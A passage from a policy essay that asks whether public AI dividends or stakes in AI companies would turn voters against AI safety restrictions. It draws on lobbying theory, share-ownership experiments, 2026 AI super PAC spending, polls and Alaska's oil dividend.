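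The voter model in the previous section had the opposite result, with most recipients preferring weaker rules. In that model, voters without shares ignored the industry's losses, whereas the government in Grossman and Helpman's model counts all profits as part of general welfare from the start. Much of the disagreement about dividends is therefore about who decides AI policy. Spreading ownership should make the rules stricter if company lobbying has already made them too loose, but a dividend should make them looser if voters decide and most own no AI shares.

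A trade model leaves out much that matters for AI. It assumes that some groups have lobbies and others don't, but whether dividend recipients would organise is in dispute. The zero tariff depends on rival industries that pay to oppose each other, and people who want protection from AI have no comparable set of rich lobbies. The government's idea of general welfare excludes people who live abroad or are not yet born. The ratio zᵢ ÷ eᵢ also has no obvious counterpart in safety policy. A tariff's cost shows up in prices and a later government can repeal the tariff, whereas experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which might be irreversible.

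Estimates from trade also suggest that contributions may distort policy less than this example implies. In 1999, Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to American trade barriers and found that the government weighed general welfare dozens of times more heavily than contributions. If a were 50, the $1.90 in the example would be $1.02. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI safety rules, and the result could be very different.

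### How payments create defenders

These models all treat people's interests as given, but a programme can change those interests. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Paul Pierson's "When Effect Becomes Cause" (1993) argues that benefits give people money and a reason to organise, and shape what they think the government owes them. His *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) explains why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped. Cuts took something from people who knew they would lose it, in return for a vague gain to taxpayers. By then, beneficiaries had also formed groups that were ready to defend the programmes.

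Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces this process through Social Security, the American public pension. As its payments grew, older people gained income, time in retirement and a common interest, and they became the most politically active age group. Richer people take part more in most kinds of politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more likely to act on Social Security because they depended on it more.

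That finding is a reason to worry about a future in which people live on AI dividends, but it is less relevant to a dividend of $1,000 on top of a salary. Social Security also took decades to build its constituency. Pensioners defend their pensions without campaigning for the employers whose payroll taxes help to pay for them. Recipients of an AI dividend might likewise demand that the Treasury make up a shortfall rather than demand an end to the pause. Alaska's campaigns over oil taxes and its dividend offer a closer test of whether people who defend a dividend also defend the industry that funds it.

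People may not know that they receive a benefit. In a 2008 survey that Suzanne Mettler analyses in *The Submerged State* (2011), 60% of people who had claimed the mortgage interest tax deduction and 44% of Social Security recipients said they had never used a government social programme. By this logic, shares in a child's Trump Account would create fewer defenders than a yearly cheque marked "AI dividend", and public spending on health care or housing might create fewer still. Supporters who want the dividend to last have a reason to make it visible, which would also make any cut more visible.

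Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 how a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority. In a group of 100 voters, for example, a reform might give 51 of them $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each. Suppose 49 of the winners know who they are, while the remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will win and 49 will lose. Each of those 51 expects to lose about 76 cents, so they all vote no and the reform fails. If it had passed, the other two winners would have learned that they gained, and the new majority would have kept it.

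A pause could face the same difficulty. It might save many jobs, but few workers could be sure theirs was among them, while every recipient could see the smaller cheque. The bias would help a restriction already in place, because lifting it would then be the change, and people could not be sure who would lose from it. A country that adopted safety rules before paying its first dividend would also have no earlier, higher payment for people to miss.

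### Why a loss can stir people whom a gain did not

In "Prospect Theory" (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They later estimated that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. Before a dividend exists, $1,000 is one election promise among many. Once people have received it for several years, they include it in their household budgets, and a cut feels like a loss. A cut also affects all recipients at once, which gives strangers a shared grievance.

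American pensioners reacted this way in 1989. A year earlier, Congress had expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to protect members against very high medical bills. Better-off members would owe a surtax of up to $800 a year to help pay for it. Most members would have owed no surtax, but many believed otherwise after campaigners sent letters against the law. The protests were so fierce that Congress repealed most of the law, including the new protection. The surtax was similar in size to the proposed AI cheque, although pensioners already had strong organisations and a habit of voting.

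In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argues that voters punish a legislator only if they notice an effect, connect it with a government decision and can see the legislator's part in that decision. Few recipients would on their own connect a smaller cheque with a pause in AI development, but an AI company could point out the connection.

### Companies that organise their users

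Companies have organised large groups against restrictions before. In 2019 California passed a law that would have made many Uber and Lyft drivers employees, with rights to a minimum wage and sick pay. The two companies joined with delivery firms to put Proposition 22 on the November 2020 ballot. It would keep drivers as contractors and give them some smaller benefits. The companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents. Uber also used its app to warn passengers of higher prices and longer waits, and sent drivers messages supporting the measure. Some drivers sued over the pressure. Almost 59% of voters approved Proposition 22, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

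The companies paid for the lawyers, signature gathering and advertising, so a passenger only had to tick a box. In Olson's terms, they cut c almost to nothing. The effect of the messages in the app is hard to separate from that of $200 million of conventional campaigning, because the passengers and drivers who received them could also see the advertisements. Passengers had no shares in Uber, and an AI company could appeal to its users in the same way without any dividend. A dividend would therefore add one more argument to a method that already works.

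New York's attempt to cap ride-hailing resembles a compute limit more closely. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of companies like Uber while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars, and made it easy to email the mayor. The city shelved the cap. Three years later, with streets more crowded and taxi drivers in financial distress, the city council passed one.

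Airbnb organised the people who rent out their homes on its site. In 2015 San Francisco voted on Proposition F, which would have limited short-term rentals to 75 nights a year. Airbnb spent about $8 million and recruited hosts and guests to canvass, and 55% of voters rejected the measure. The company then announced plans for home-sharing clubs in 100 cities. Its hosts still lost in New York, where a registration law enforced from 2023 removed most short-term listings.

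Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue in "Are We All Amazon Primed?" (2020) that platforms draw political power from consumers who rely on them and may turn against a politician who threatens the service. The cases of Uber and Airbnb suggest that this power can defeat or delay a rule but may not last once the harm becomes obvious.

Dividend recipients would be harder to mobilise than Airbnb hosts or Uber drivers, who can lose much of their income under a new rule, but there would be far more recipients. An AI company could use its chatbot to tell each user how much a bill would reduce their next cheque, and include a button to contact Congress.

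### Public stakes as a political strategy

In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that Americans could benefit from AI's success and that "if they do that, they're going to like it better", according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that some industry leaders also expect public stakes to improve the technology's image. They have reason to want that, since The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* cites a poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

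OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share AI's gains with the public, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The Financial Times gave a more political account of OpenAI's offer of a stake, writing that the company wanted to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration", as quoted in *FT* (2026), a post on the German blog Neunetz. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the proposal a "political move" to gain the administration's favour, in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). These are other people's interpretations of OpenAI's motives, but they are plausible because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

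Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Altman's main audience may be investors. In Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, he says a public stake would signal that the government was on the company's side and would steer contracts to it. He points to Intel, where Washington took a stake and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then reportedly called other technology leaders and pressed them to consider the company as a supplier. If this is what OpenAI wants, a stake could serve its purpose even if it didn't change voters' minds.

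Altman also asked to meet Senator Bernie Sanders. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, he told Sanders that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50%. Sanders's team said the 50% stake was meant to give the public power over decisions. A 5% stake would bring in little money and few votes, so it would give the public some reason to want OpenAI to succeed but hardly any ability to restrain it. For now the stake would be worth about $6 a year to each American, which seems too little to make anyone forgive a lost job or a higher electricity bill.

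### What AI companies' allies spent in 2026

Industry money entered the 2026 elections mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). That total includes spending by both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national standard, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

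Leading the Future fits Olson's theory well. Four people gave it $75 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave the other $25 million. If every recipient of a Sanders dividend contributed about $1, which is 1% of a $102 loss, they would raise about $350 million. That is more than four times what all the AI super PACs spent, but someone would have to persuade the recipients to contribute.

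AI companies do not form a single bloc against restrictions. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which supports AI regulation. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic may believe in the rules it supports, or it may expect them to burden its rivals more than itself, as Stigler's theory of regulation would suggest.

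The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. By Sataua's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner was hardly an opponent of regulation.

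Both networks then became cautious. Sledge found in late October that they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The industry spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where $4.8 million went to support the Republican Darline Graham, part of it from a separate super PAC that supports data centres. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

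Win rates can hide such failures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Backing safe candidates can still earn goodwill, and White notes that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of its money.

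The results suggest why dividend recipients might appeal to AI companies as allies. Money alone did not overcome voters' hostility, and a voter who would lose a cheque is a more persuasive opponent of restrictions than a billionaire protecting profits. But the companies' allies have not supported every dividend proposal. Bores proposed one during his campaign and told Axios that the companies' response would show whether they were serious about sharing AI's wealth. Leading the Future kept trying to defeat him. His dividend would have been funded partly by a tax on AI use, which gave the group's donors a financial reason to oppose him in addition to his record on regulation.

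## Whether owning a stake changes people's political views

If owning a stake makes people less supportive of safety rules, an AI company could more easily rally dividend recipients against a pause. Margalit and Shayo (2017), in *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, cite a survey from the 1990s in which 66% of investors wanted a cut in capital gains tax, compared with 46% of other people. But many of those investors probably held conservative views before they invested. To rule out such differences, researchers in Israel and in England gave shares to randomly chosen participants.

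### Israeli voters who received shares

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) describe an experiment they ran before the Israeli election of March 2015. From a sample of 1,345 Jewish Israelis who had voted before, they randomly chose 1,036 and offered them financial assets worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 got nothing. Most of the assets were shares in an Israeli or Palestinian bank, telephone company or stock index fund. Some people instead got vouchers to buy into such a fund. Participants kept their assets for up to seven weeks. Each week they could trade a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision.

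Israel's parties divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, with the left more willing to restart peace talks. In the group with assets, 30.9% voted for the left and 31.2% for the right, compared with 24.8% and 35.8% in the group without. Adjusting for people's earlier votes and personal characteristics barely changed the differences between the groups, although the difference in the right's share could more easily be due to chance. Jha and Shayo had recruited extra centrist voters, who switch parties more readily. When they weighted the sample to match the electorate, ownership raised the left's share by 4.3 percentage points and lowered the right's by 5.1. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

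Such a small gift moved a surprisingly large number of votes. Participants don't seem to have guessed what the researchers wanted to find. The political questions came in separate, anonymous surveys, and when the researchers asked the asset holders what the study might show, only one mentioned the election.

Several checks by Jha and Shayo counted against financial self-interest as the explanation for this result, so it supports the critics of AI dividends less than it first appears to. Shareholders did have a financial reason to vote for progress towards peace, which tends to raise share prices in the region. But the researchers had made about a third of the owners, again chosen at random, cash out the weekend before the election. Those people had no money at stake on polling day, yet their votes shifted at least as much as other owners' did. Owners of $100 in assets moved only slightly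 more than owners of $50, a difference that could easily be chance.

Owning assets changed how people saw the economy. Owners expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy than other participants did, but did not expect to be any better off themselves. They also knew more about how the stock market had performed, and a few months later they were reading more financial news. Jha and Shayo conclude that owning assets led people to reconsider what the conflict was costing the country.

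This was a weak test of self-interest, though. During the experiment, a rise of one percentage point in the right's predicted vote was associated with a fall of about 1.6% in the Israeli shares, or $1.60 on a $100 holding, and one person's vote could not move the result by anything close to a point. Jha and Shayo accept that larger stakes might give people a direct incentive. Each American's share of the Sanders fund would be worth about $20,500, or two hundred times the larger gift, so people might well vote to protect it even though the Israeli participants did not vote to protect their shares.

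### English investors and market regulation

Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo ran a similar experiment in 2016 with about 2,700 adults in England, some 60% of whom had never invested in the stock market. They gave 1,560 people £50 each to invest for six weeks in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. Another 311 made the same choices with imaginary money, and 312 put real money into assets that followed the ratings of American baseball teams. The remaining 520 did not invest.

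*How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that owning real shares moved people to the right on inequality, personal responsibility and the role of luck in success. The shift equalled 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. For all the investing groups combined, the effect had largely lasted a year later. People whose investments did well did not move noticeably further than those whose investments did badly.

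Imaginary money had no detectable effect on political views, which may mean that a financial stake matters, or just that people pay more attention when the money is real. But the group with imaginary money was only a fifth the size of the main group, and the two groups' estimates in Margalit and Shayo's 2017 draft are close enough that the difference could be chance.

Shareholders became less supportive of market regulation, which is the finding most relevant to AI. In the draft, the shift was about a fifth of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, but it passed only a loose test of statistical significance. The questions were about higher taxes on share gains, a tax on financial transactions, limits on pay in finance, and tougher rules on tax avoidance, none of which protects people from physical danger.

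Owners were also about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting people invest part of their National Insurance contributions, which help pay for the state pension, in the stock market. Britain voted to leave the European Union during the experiment, and markets became turbulent. According to the draft, support for the idea fell from about 34% to 24% among people without assets, but only from about 36% to 32% among those with them. Ownership seems to have kept people's confidence up during the turbulence. If AI shares had the same effect, it would matter most just after an AI accident, when the public is usually most willing to accept new restrictions.

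The same experiment moved people in a different direction on Europe. *Resisting Populism through Financial Market Exposure* (Jha 2026) finds that it raised the vote for staying in the European Union by 2.5 to 3.1 points, a result of borderline statistical significance. Investors were also more likely to associate the EU with economic prosperity. Neither the amount at stake nor the direction of share prices explained the effect, so Jha again attributes it to learning.

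### Self-interest, learning and attention

If owners vote out of self-interest, their views should change more when they own more, and change back when they sell. If owning shares only draws their attention to the economy for a while, the effect should fade after the experiment. If they learn from owning shares, the effect should last and shouldn't depend much on the size of the holding. The Israeli results fit the learning explanation best, and the English results mostly fit it too.

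Only self-interest directly supports the critics' argument, because it would give every recipient a reason to oppose anything that reduced their dividend. Learning about the industry could raise or lower support for a restriction. A recipient who started to follow AI companies might come to believe that a pause would waste a lot of investment, but might also read about security failures they would otherwise have missed.

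A dividend would probably also teach people less than these experiments did, because participants had to make a decision every week or lose money, whereas a dividend recipient only has to cash a cheque. However, the stakes in the experiments were tiny, so the results probably understate the effect of self-interest.

### Shares, homes and shale

UnHerd (2019) remarked that Margaret Thatcher would have been pleased with the English results. Her governments sold state companies such as British Telecom and British Gas to the public, and the number of British shareholders roughly tripled during the 1980s. Her governments also let council tenants buy their homes at a large discount, and more than a million did. Many Conservatives hoped the new owners would vote for them.

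New owners were more Conservative than people who had not bought, but many had been Conservative before they bought. *How Britain Votes* (1985), by Anthony Heath, Roger Jowell and John Curtice, compared people's votes in 1979 and 1983 and found that Labour lost support at about the same rate among tenants who bought their homes as among tenants who did not. Peter Saunders and Colin Harris followed people through the sale of the water companies in 1989 and found little sign that buying shares had changed their politics. But Geoffrey Garrett argued in "The Political Consequences of Thatcherism" (1992) that the sales did help the Conservatives.

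Studies that follow the same people over time account for differences that existed before they bought a home, but not for other changes that happened around the time of the purchase. A tenant who gets a better job may buy a home and start voting Conservative in the same year, without either causing the other.

The evidence from Finland is cleaner because people there became shareholders without choosing to. When customer-owned telephone companies became listed companies, their customers received tradable shares. Markku Kaustia, Samuli Knüpfer and Sami Torstila found in "Stock Ownership and Political Behavior" (2016) that right-of-centre parties then gained roughly two or three percentage points in the affected areas, and that changes in wealth did not seem to explain the gain. An AI dividend would also turn people who had never chosen to invest into owners. But the Finnish study measured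 support for parties, and voters can move to the right without wanting weaker rules for telephone companies.

In the United States, the spread of fracking suddenly made some places much richer. "Voter Preferences and Political Change" (2015), by Viktar Fedaseyeu, Erik Gilje and Philip Strahan, compares areas with and without a shale boom. Republicans gained votes after the booms, and the areas' representatives in Congress voted more conservatively, even on matters unrelated to energy. An area's earlier politics can't easily explain the change, because the booms depended on where the shale was and when better drilling methods made it valuable.

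The shale study has a different weakness. A boom brings royalties to landowners, but it also brings jobs, tax revenue and new residents, all of which could affect an election, whereas a yearly cheque would bring only money. The result is more relevant to towns that depend on data centres, or to a future in which AI income supports most households, than to a $1,000 dividend. A general move towards the Republicans also does not show that voters wanted looser rules on drilling. "The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict" (2018), by Jasmine Cooper, Sung Eun Kim and Johannes Urpelainen, comes closer to that question by linking the gas boom to more votes against environmental protection in the House of Representatives.

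### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight ran and sponsored a survey asking 1,690 American adults about moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that respondents were randomly shown one of two versions of the question. Support was 69% when the question did not mention Senator Bernie Sanders and 64% when it did. Among Republicans, support dropped from 59% to 48% when he was named.

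Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes the version of the poll question that names Sanders. The question describes a law to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", but doesn't mention a cheque or any cost to current shareholders. The answers show that the public likes the idea of owning AI companies, but not how people would behave once they were receiving money from those companies.

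The same people strongly supported safety rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system that posed a risk, and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. Since 69% supported the transfer, at least 49% must have supported both the transfer and the power to block releases. So about half of Americans see no conflict between owning AI companies and restraining them, at least while the dividend is hypothetical.

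Other polls also find wide support for restrictions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most Californians put safety ahead of innovation. YouGov found in 2023 that around 60% of Americans supported pausing some kinds of AI development and about 20% opposed it.

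A dividend would have to move a fifth of all adults from supporting a pause to opposing it before the two sides were equal. The shift in the Israeli experiment was about a quarter of that size. A similar effect would leave a clear majority in favour of a pause, although it could still change the result of a close vote in Congress or help a well-funded campaign. Support for a pause may also be weaker than it appears, because people often support a rule in a poll until someone tells them its downsides.

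Pollsters could learn more about ownership by asking people whether they have money in the stock market. Michael Dickens suggested something like this in the discussion under ScienceMon's forum post *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* (2026). He worried that a stake in AI might soften the public's hostility to it and so make safety rules harder to pass, but he guessed that people would still hate AI even if they made money from it. As a basic check, he proposed comparing how people with and without retirement accounts feel about AI, since almost all such accounts include some AI shares.

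Dickens conceded that differences in wealth and job stability would probably distort the comparison. People with retirement accounts are more likely to have secure jobs, and so have less to fear from automation. If account holders liked AI more, owning shares might not be the reason.

Automatic enrolment could help with this. Some employers put new staff into a retirement plan unless they opt out. A researcher could compare people hired in the months before a company introduced this policy with people hired in the months after. The two groups should have similar pay and jobs, but more of the later group would own shares. The main difficulty is that many of them might not know that their plan invests in AI.

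### An experiment that would test the claim

A survey experiment could separate the effect of a dividend from everything that usually comes with owning shares. Suppose a pollster randomly assigns 7,500 American adults to five groups of 1,500. Everyone reads about the same safety restriction and the same estimate that it would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. The groups differ only in the payment described.

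| Group | Yearly payment to every adult | What the restriction does to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | $1,000 from general taxes | Nothing |
| 3 | $1,000 from a public fund of AI shares | Cuts it by $100 |
| 4 | $10,000 from general taxes | Nothing |
| 5 | $10,000 from a public fund of AI shares | Cuts it by $1,000 |

The most important comparison is between people who receive the same payment from different sources. Groups 2 and 3 would both expect $1,000, so if group 3 were less willing to accept the restriction, the difference would have to come from the link to AI companies rather than the money itself. Groups 4 and 5 repeat the test for a future in which the dividend provides much of people's income. If self-interest affects people's views, the gap between groups 4 and 5 should be clearly larger than the gap between groups 2 and 3. Group 1 would show whether any payment changes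 people's views, perhaps by making them feel more secure.

The restriction should be specific. A third of each group could consider a one-year pause in training models more powerful than today's, a third a compute limit, and a third a ban on releasing a model that had failed a safety test. The survey should give the reason for each rule, and the question about supporting it should come before any question about AI in general. Otherwise people who have just said they like AI might feel obliged to oppose the rule.

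With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points between any two of them. Combining the small and large payment groups would lower that to about 3.5 points. The study would probably detect an effect as large as the one in Israel, but it could miss a much smaller one.

A survey like this, about an imaginary cheque, might miss much of the anger that cutting a real one would cause. A slower and more expensive version could use real money. Researchers could give some people $500 in a fund of AI companies, others $500 in a fund without any, and others $500 in cash, then send both groups of fund owners a payment every three months for two years. Unlike the Israeli and English participants, the fund owners would not trade, because dividend recipients wouldn't either. Researchers would ask about AI policy in separate, anonymous surveys, as in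 Israel, so that participants didn't connect the questions with the gift.

Halfway through, the researchers could buy back the AI holdings of a randomly chosen half of the owners. If the former owners' support for restrictions then returned to the level of the cash group while the remaining owners' support stayed lower, self-interest would be the likely cause of the difference. Near the end, the researchers could send some participants a message saying how much a proposed pause would reduce their next payment, with a link for writing to Congress. They could then count how many people wrote, to test whether a stake can move people to act as well as change their survey answers.

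## What Alaska's voters defend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982. In that time, Alaskans have voted on how to use the state's oil savings and how heavily to tax oil producers. Those votes are a way to check whether people who defend the dividend also defend the industry that first funded it.

### From the oil well to the cheque

Much of Alaska's oil lies under land that the state owns. Money from it reaches residents in five steps:

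1. Oil companies pay the state a royalty, which is a share of the value of the oil they pump. They also pay taxes on production, property and profits.
2. At least a quarter of the royalties goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that voters added to the state constitution in 1976.
3. A state corporation invests the fund in shares, property and other assets around the world, with very little in Alaska.
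4. Each year the state can withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over five years.
5. The legislature divides the withdrawal between public services and the dividend.

A year's oil output barely affects the dividend by this route. A quarter of the royalties is only about a tenth of the state's oil revenue (Goldsmith 2010, *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*), and the fund is already large, at $86.8 billion in April 2026 (Johnston 2026, *Fiscal Policy*). Suppose royalties add $500 million a year. If oil output halved for one year, the fund would be $250 million smaller, and the yearly withdrawal would eventually fall by $12.5 million. Even if the legislature took all of that from the dividend, each of the roughly 600,000 recipients would lose only about $21 a year. A 10% fall in the fund's investments would cost them about 35 times as much.

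The state budget creates a stronger link. Until 2016 the state set the dividend by a formula that paid out half of the fund's average earnings over five years. The formula is still law, but the legislature now chooses the amount, and the dividend competes with schools and police for money. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fund supplied 59.8% of the $6.3 billion in unrestricted state revenue and oil supplied 30.1%, according to a presentation by Senator Cathy Giessel summarised in Commonwealth North's *Fiscal Policy* (2026). If oil revenue halved, the state would lose about $950 million a year. Giessel put the cost of a $1,000 dividend at about $680 million, so cancelling it would not cover the loss.

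Recipients may not see the connection this way. Johnston reports that Will Stapp, a Republican legislator who defends the dividend, told a forum in April 2026 that most Alaskans think of it as their personal share of the state's minerals. If Stapp is right, some recipients might defend oil companies because they overestimate how much the cheque depends on current drilling.

### What Governor Hammond wanted

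Jay Hammond, Alaska's governor from 1974 to 1982, began trying to set up something like the dividend in the 1960s, when he ran the local government of Bristol Bay. People who lived elsewhere received 97% of the income from the area's salmon catch. He proposed a 3% tax on the catch, with the proceeds going into an investment account in which every resident would get one new share each year. Voters rejected the tax twice, and Hammond concluded that they had reacted only to the word "tax".

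As governor, Hammond persuaded the legislature to double a tax on natural gas by pairing it with a $150 income tax credit for every resident. Hardly anyone remembered the credit, so he decided that any future dividend should arrive as a cheque that people would notice.

Hammond gave seven reasons for the dividend in a memoir that Moss (2012) included in *The Governor's Solution*. Some were specific to Alaska or to his own politics, such as taking people off welfare and ending arguments over state funding of abortion. He also wanted to "pit collective greed against selective greed", because well-connected groups had been getting subsidies at everyone else's expense. In one year, the state lost more money on cheap loans to 6% of the population than it paid to everyone in dividends.

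Two of Hammond's reasons for the dividend bear directly on AI. He wanted a "militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund. He also hoped that a sense of ownership would lead Alaskans to "support healthy resource development and resist unhealthy versions". He considered a project healthy if it was environmentally sound, if most Alaskans wanted it, and if it paid its own way and benefited all the people.

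Hammond thought of Alaskans as owners of the oil, with the companies as their tenants. Such an owner and the companies each want as much as possible of the resource rent, the income from a natural resource above the full cost of producing it. Dividend recipients might therefore favour higher oil taxes, as long as the taxes did not drive the companies away. Under the Sanders fund, citizens would instead own half of the AI companies' shares, so they would have the same interest as the other shareholders.

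### How well recipients guarded the fund

The first large test came in 1999, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit. Governor Tony Knowles asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to help cover it. Under the proposal, the state would first pay dividends and protect the fund against inflation, but 83% voted no (Marks 2017, *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*). The vote was only advisory, and legislators already had the legal power to spend the earnings, so Knowles's decision to ask suggests how much politicians feared the dividend's recipients.

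Alaska has another savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, which holds the proceeds of legal disputes with oil companies and pays no dividend. Legislators were supposed to repay whatever they took from it, but Hammond complained that they had not repaid a cent, and by 2017 Marks expected it to be nearly empty within about a year. Legislators drained the reserve first even though spending from it usually takes three-quarters of each chamber, while a simple majority can spend the Permanent Fund's earnings. This is strong evidence for Hammond's militant ring, although the reserve, unlike the Fund, was meant for emergencies.

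A fund can survive without dividend recipients to defend it. Norway's oil fund has never paid citizens a dividend, and by 2017 it held about twice as much per person as Alaska's. Marks estimates that if Alaska had kept the $21 billion it had paid in dividends by then, the Permanent Fund would have been worth about $80 billion more. But Alberta, in Canada, had no dividend and no firm rule for adding to its fund, and the fund stopped growing. Norway saved more partly because it kept its income and sales taxes when the oil money arrived, whereas Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980. Hammond called the repeal his state's most stupid decision and regretted not vetoing it.

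Alaska's dividend recipients failed to protect their full payment in 2016. Oil prices had collapsed, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, so each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, led opponents in a lawsuit against the governor, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature did not have to follow the dividend formula. In 2018 the legislature began to spend part of the fund's income on public services. Recipients had prevented this for more than three decades, but they no longer could once the state had used up most of its other savings.

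People seem to mind a cut much more when a politician makes it. Goldsmith notes that the dividend fell 37% in 2009 and that such swings had not worried recipients, who understood that the payment moved with the fund's earnings. The legislature also once shrank everyone's payment by making slightly more people eligible, and the public did not notice. Walker's veto, by contrast, led to a lawsuit and ten years of political conflict. Giessel, then president of the state senate, had supported smaller dividends, and in 2020 she lost her Republican primary to a challenger who wanted the full amount. She won the seat back in 2022, after Alaska opened its primaries to all voters.

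If a pause in AI development lowered share prices and therefore the next dividend, recipients might accept the drop as calmly as Alaskans did in 2009. A company that wanted to end the pause would have to persuade them that the drop was more like the one in 2016.

### Promises of a bigger cheque

In 2018 the Republican Mike Dunleavy ran for governor on a promise to pay the full dividend and to give back what residents had lost since Walker's veto. He won with about 51% of the vote, against about 44% for the Democrat Mark Begich. Walker, who was seeking re-election as an independent, had left the race less than three weeks before election day. The dividend probably helped Dunleavy, but he also campaigned against crime, in a state that usually votes Republican, so no one can tell from the result alone how many votes the promise won him.

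Dunleavy never paid back the missing money. When he cut public services in 2019 to fund a larger dividend, opponents started a campaign to recall him. The recall never reached the ballot, and he won a second term in 2022, weeks after the state paid recipients $3,284 each, its largest dividend so far. The Alaska Current (2026), an opinionated news site, counts the promise of large payments among his failures.

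The legislature was willing to go well against dividend recipients in the 2026 budget. Dunleavy's last budget proposal included $2.2 billion for a full dividend, nearly a third of the state's general spending, according to a former senator quoted by Commonwealth North. Each recipient would have received about $3,700. Stapp and his colleagues in the House voted for $1,500. Johnston describes the messages Stapp then received from constituents, some profane and some violent in tone. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports a final Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) of $1,000, plus a separate $200 for energy costs.

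A month after those payments began, Alaskans elected a governor who had not promised the biggest cheque. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won 50.8% of first-choice votes (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). Bernadette Wilson, the Republican whom President Trump had endorsed, got 28.1%. Two other Republicans, Dave Bronson and Treg Taylor, got 13.6% and 7.7%.

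Wilson had promised in her official candidate statement (2026) to restore the full dividend. Bronson replied at a September forum, without naming her, that cutting government could not pay for it even if the state fired all its workers (News From The States, 2026). At an October debate, Kreiss-Tomkins proposed constitutional limits on spending that would keep a dividend affordable in the long run (Davis, 2026). He also wanted to make the oil company Hilcorp pay corporate income tax. In his candidate statement, he criticised a legislator who had voted to give oil companies "a massive tax break".

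The result is weak evidence against the idea that a dividend makes voters back whoever promises the most money or treats the industry most gently. Democrats did well across the country that day, and three Republicans were attacking one another. Three former governors and the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski had also endorsed Kreiss-Tomkins, according to *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor* (Stone, 2026).

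Even so, by the general election no leading candidate wanted to end the dividend outright. Walker, who was running again, had suggested in June ending it with a final $10,000 payment to everyone (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). By August he was presenting himself as a candidate who would pay a dividend (Stone, 2026, *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*), and he did not reach the final four.

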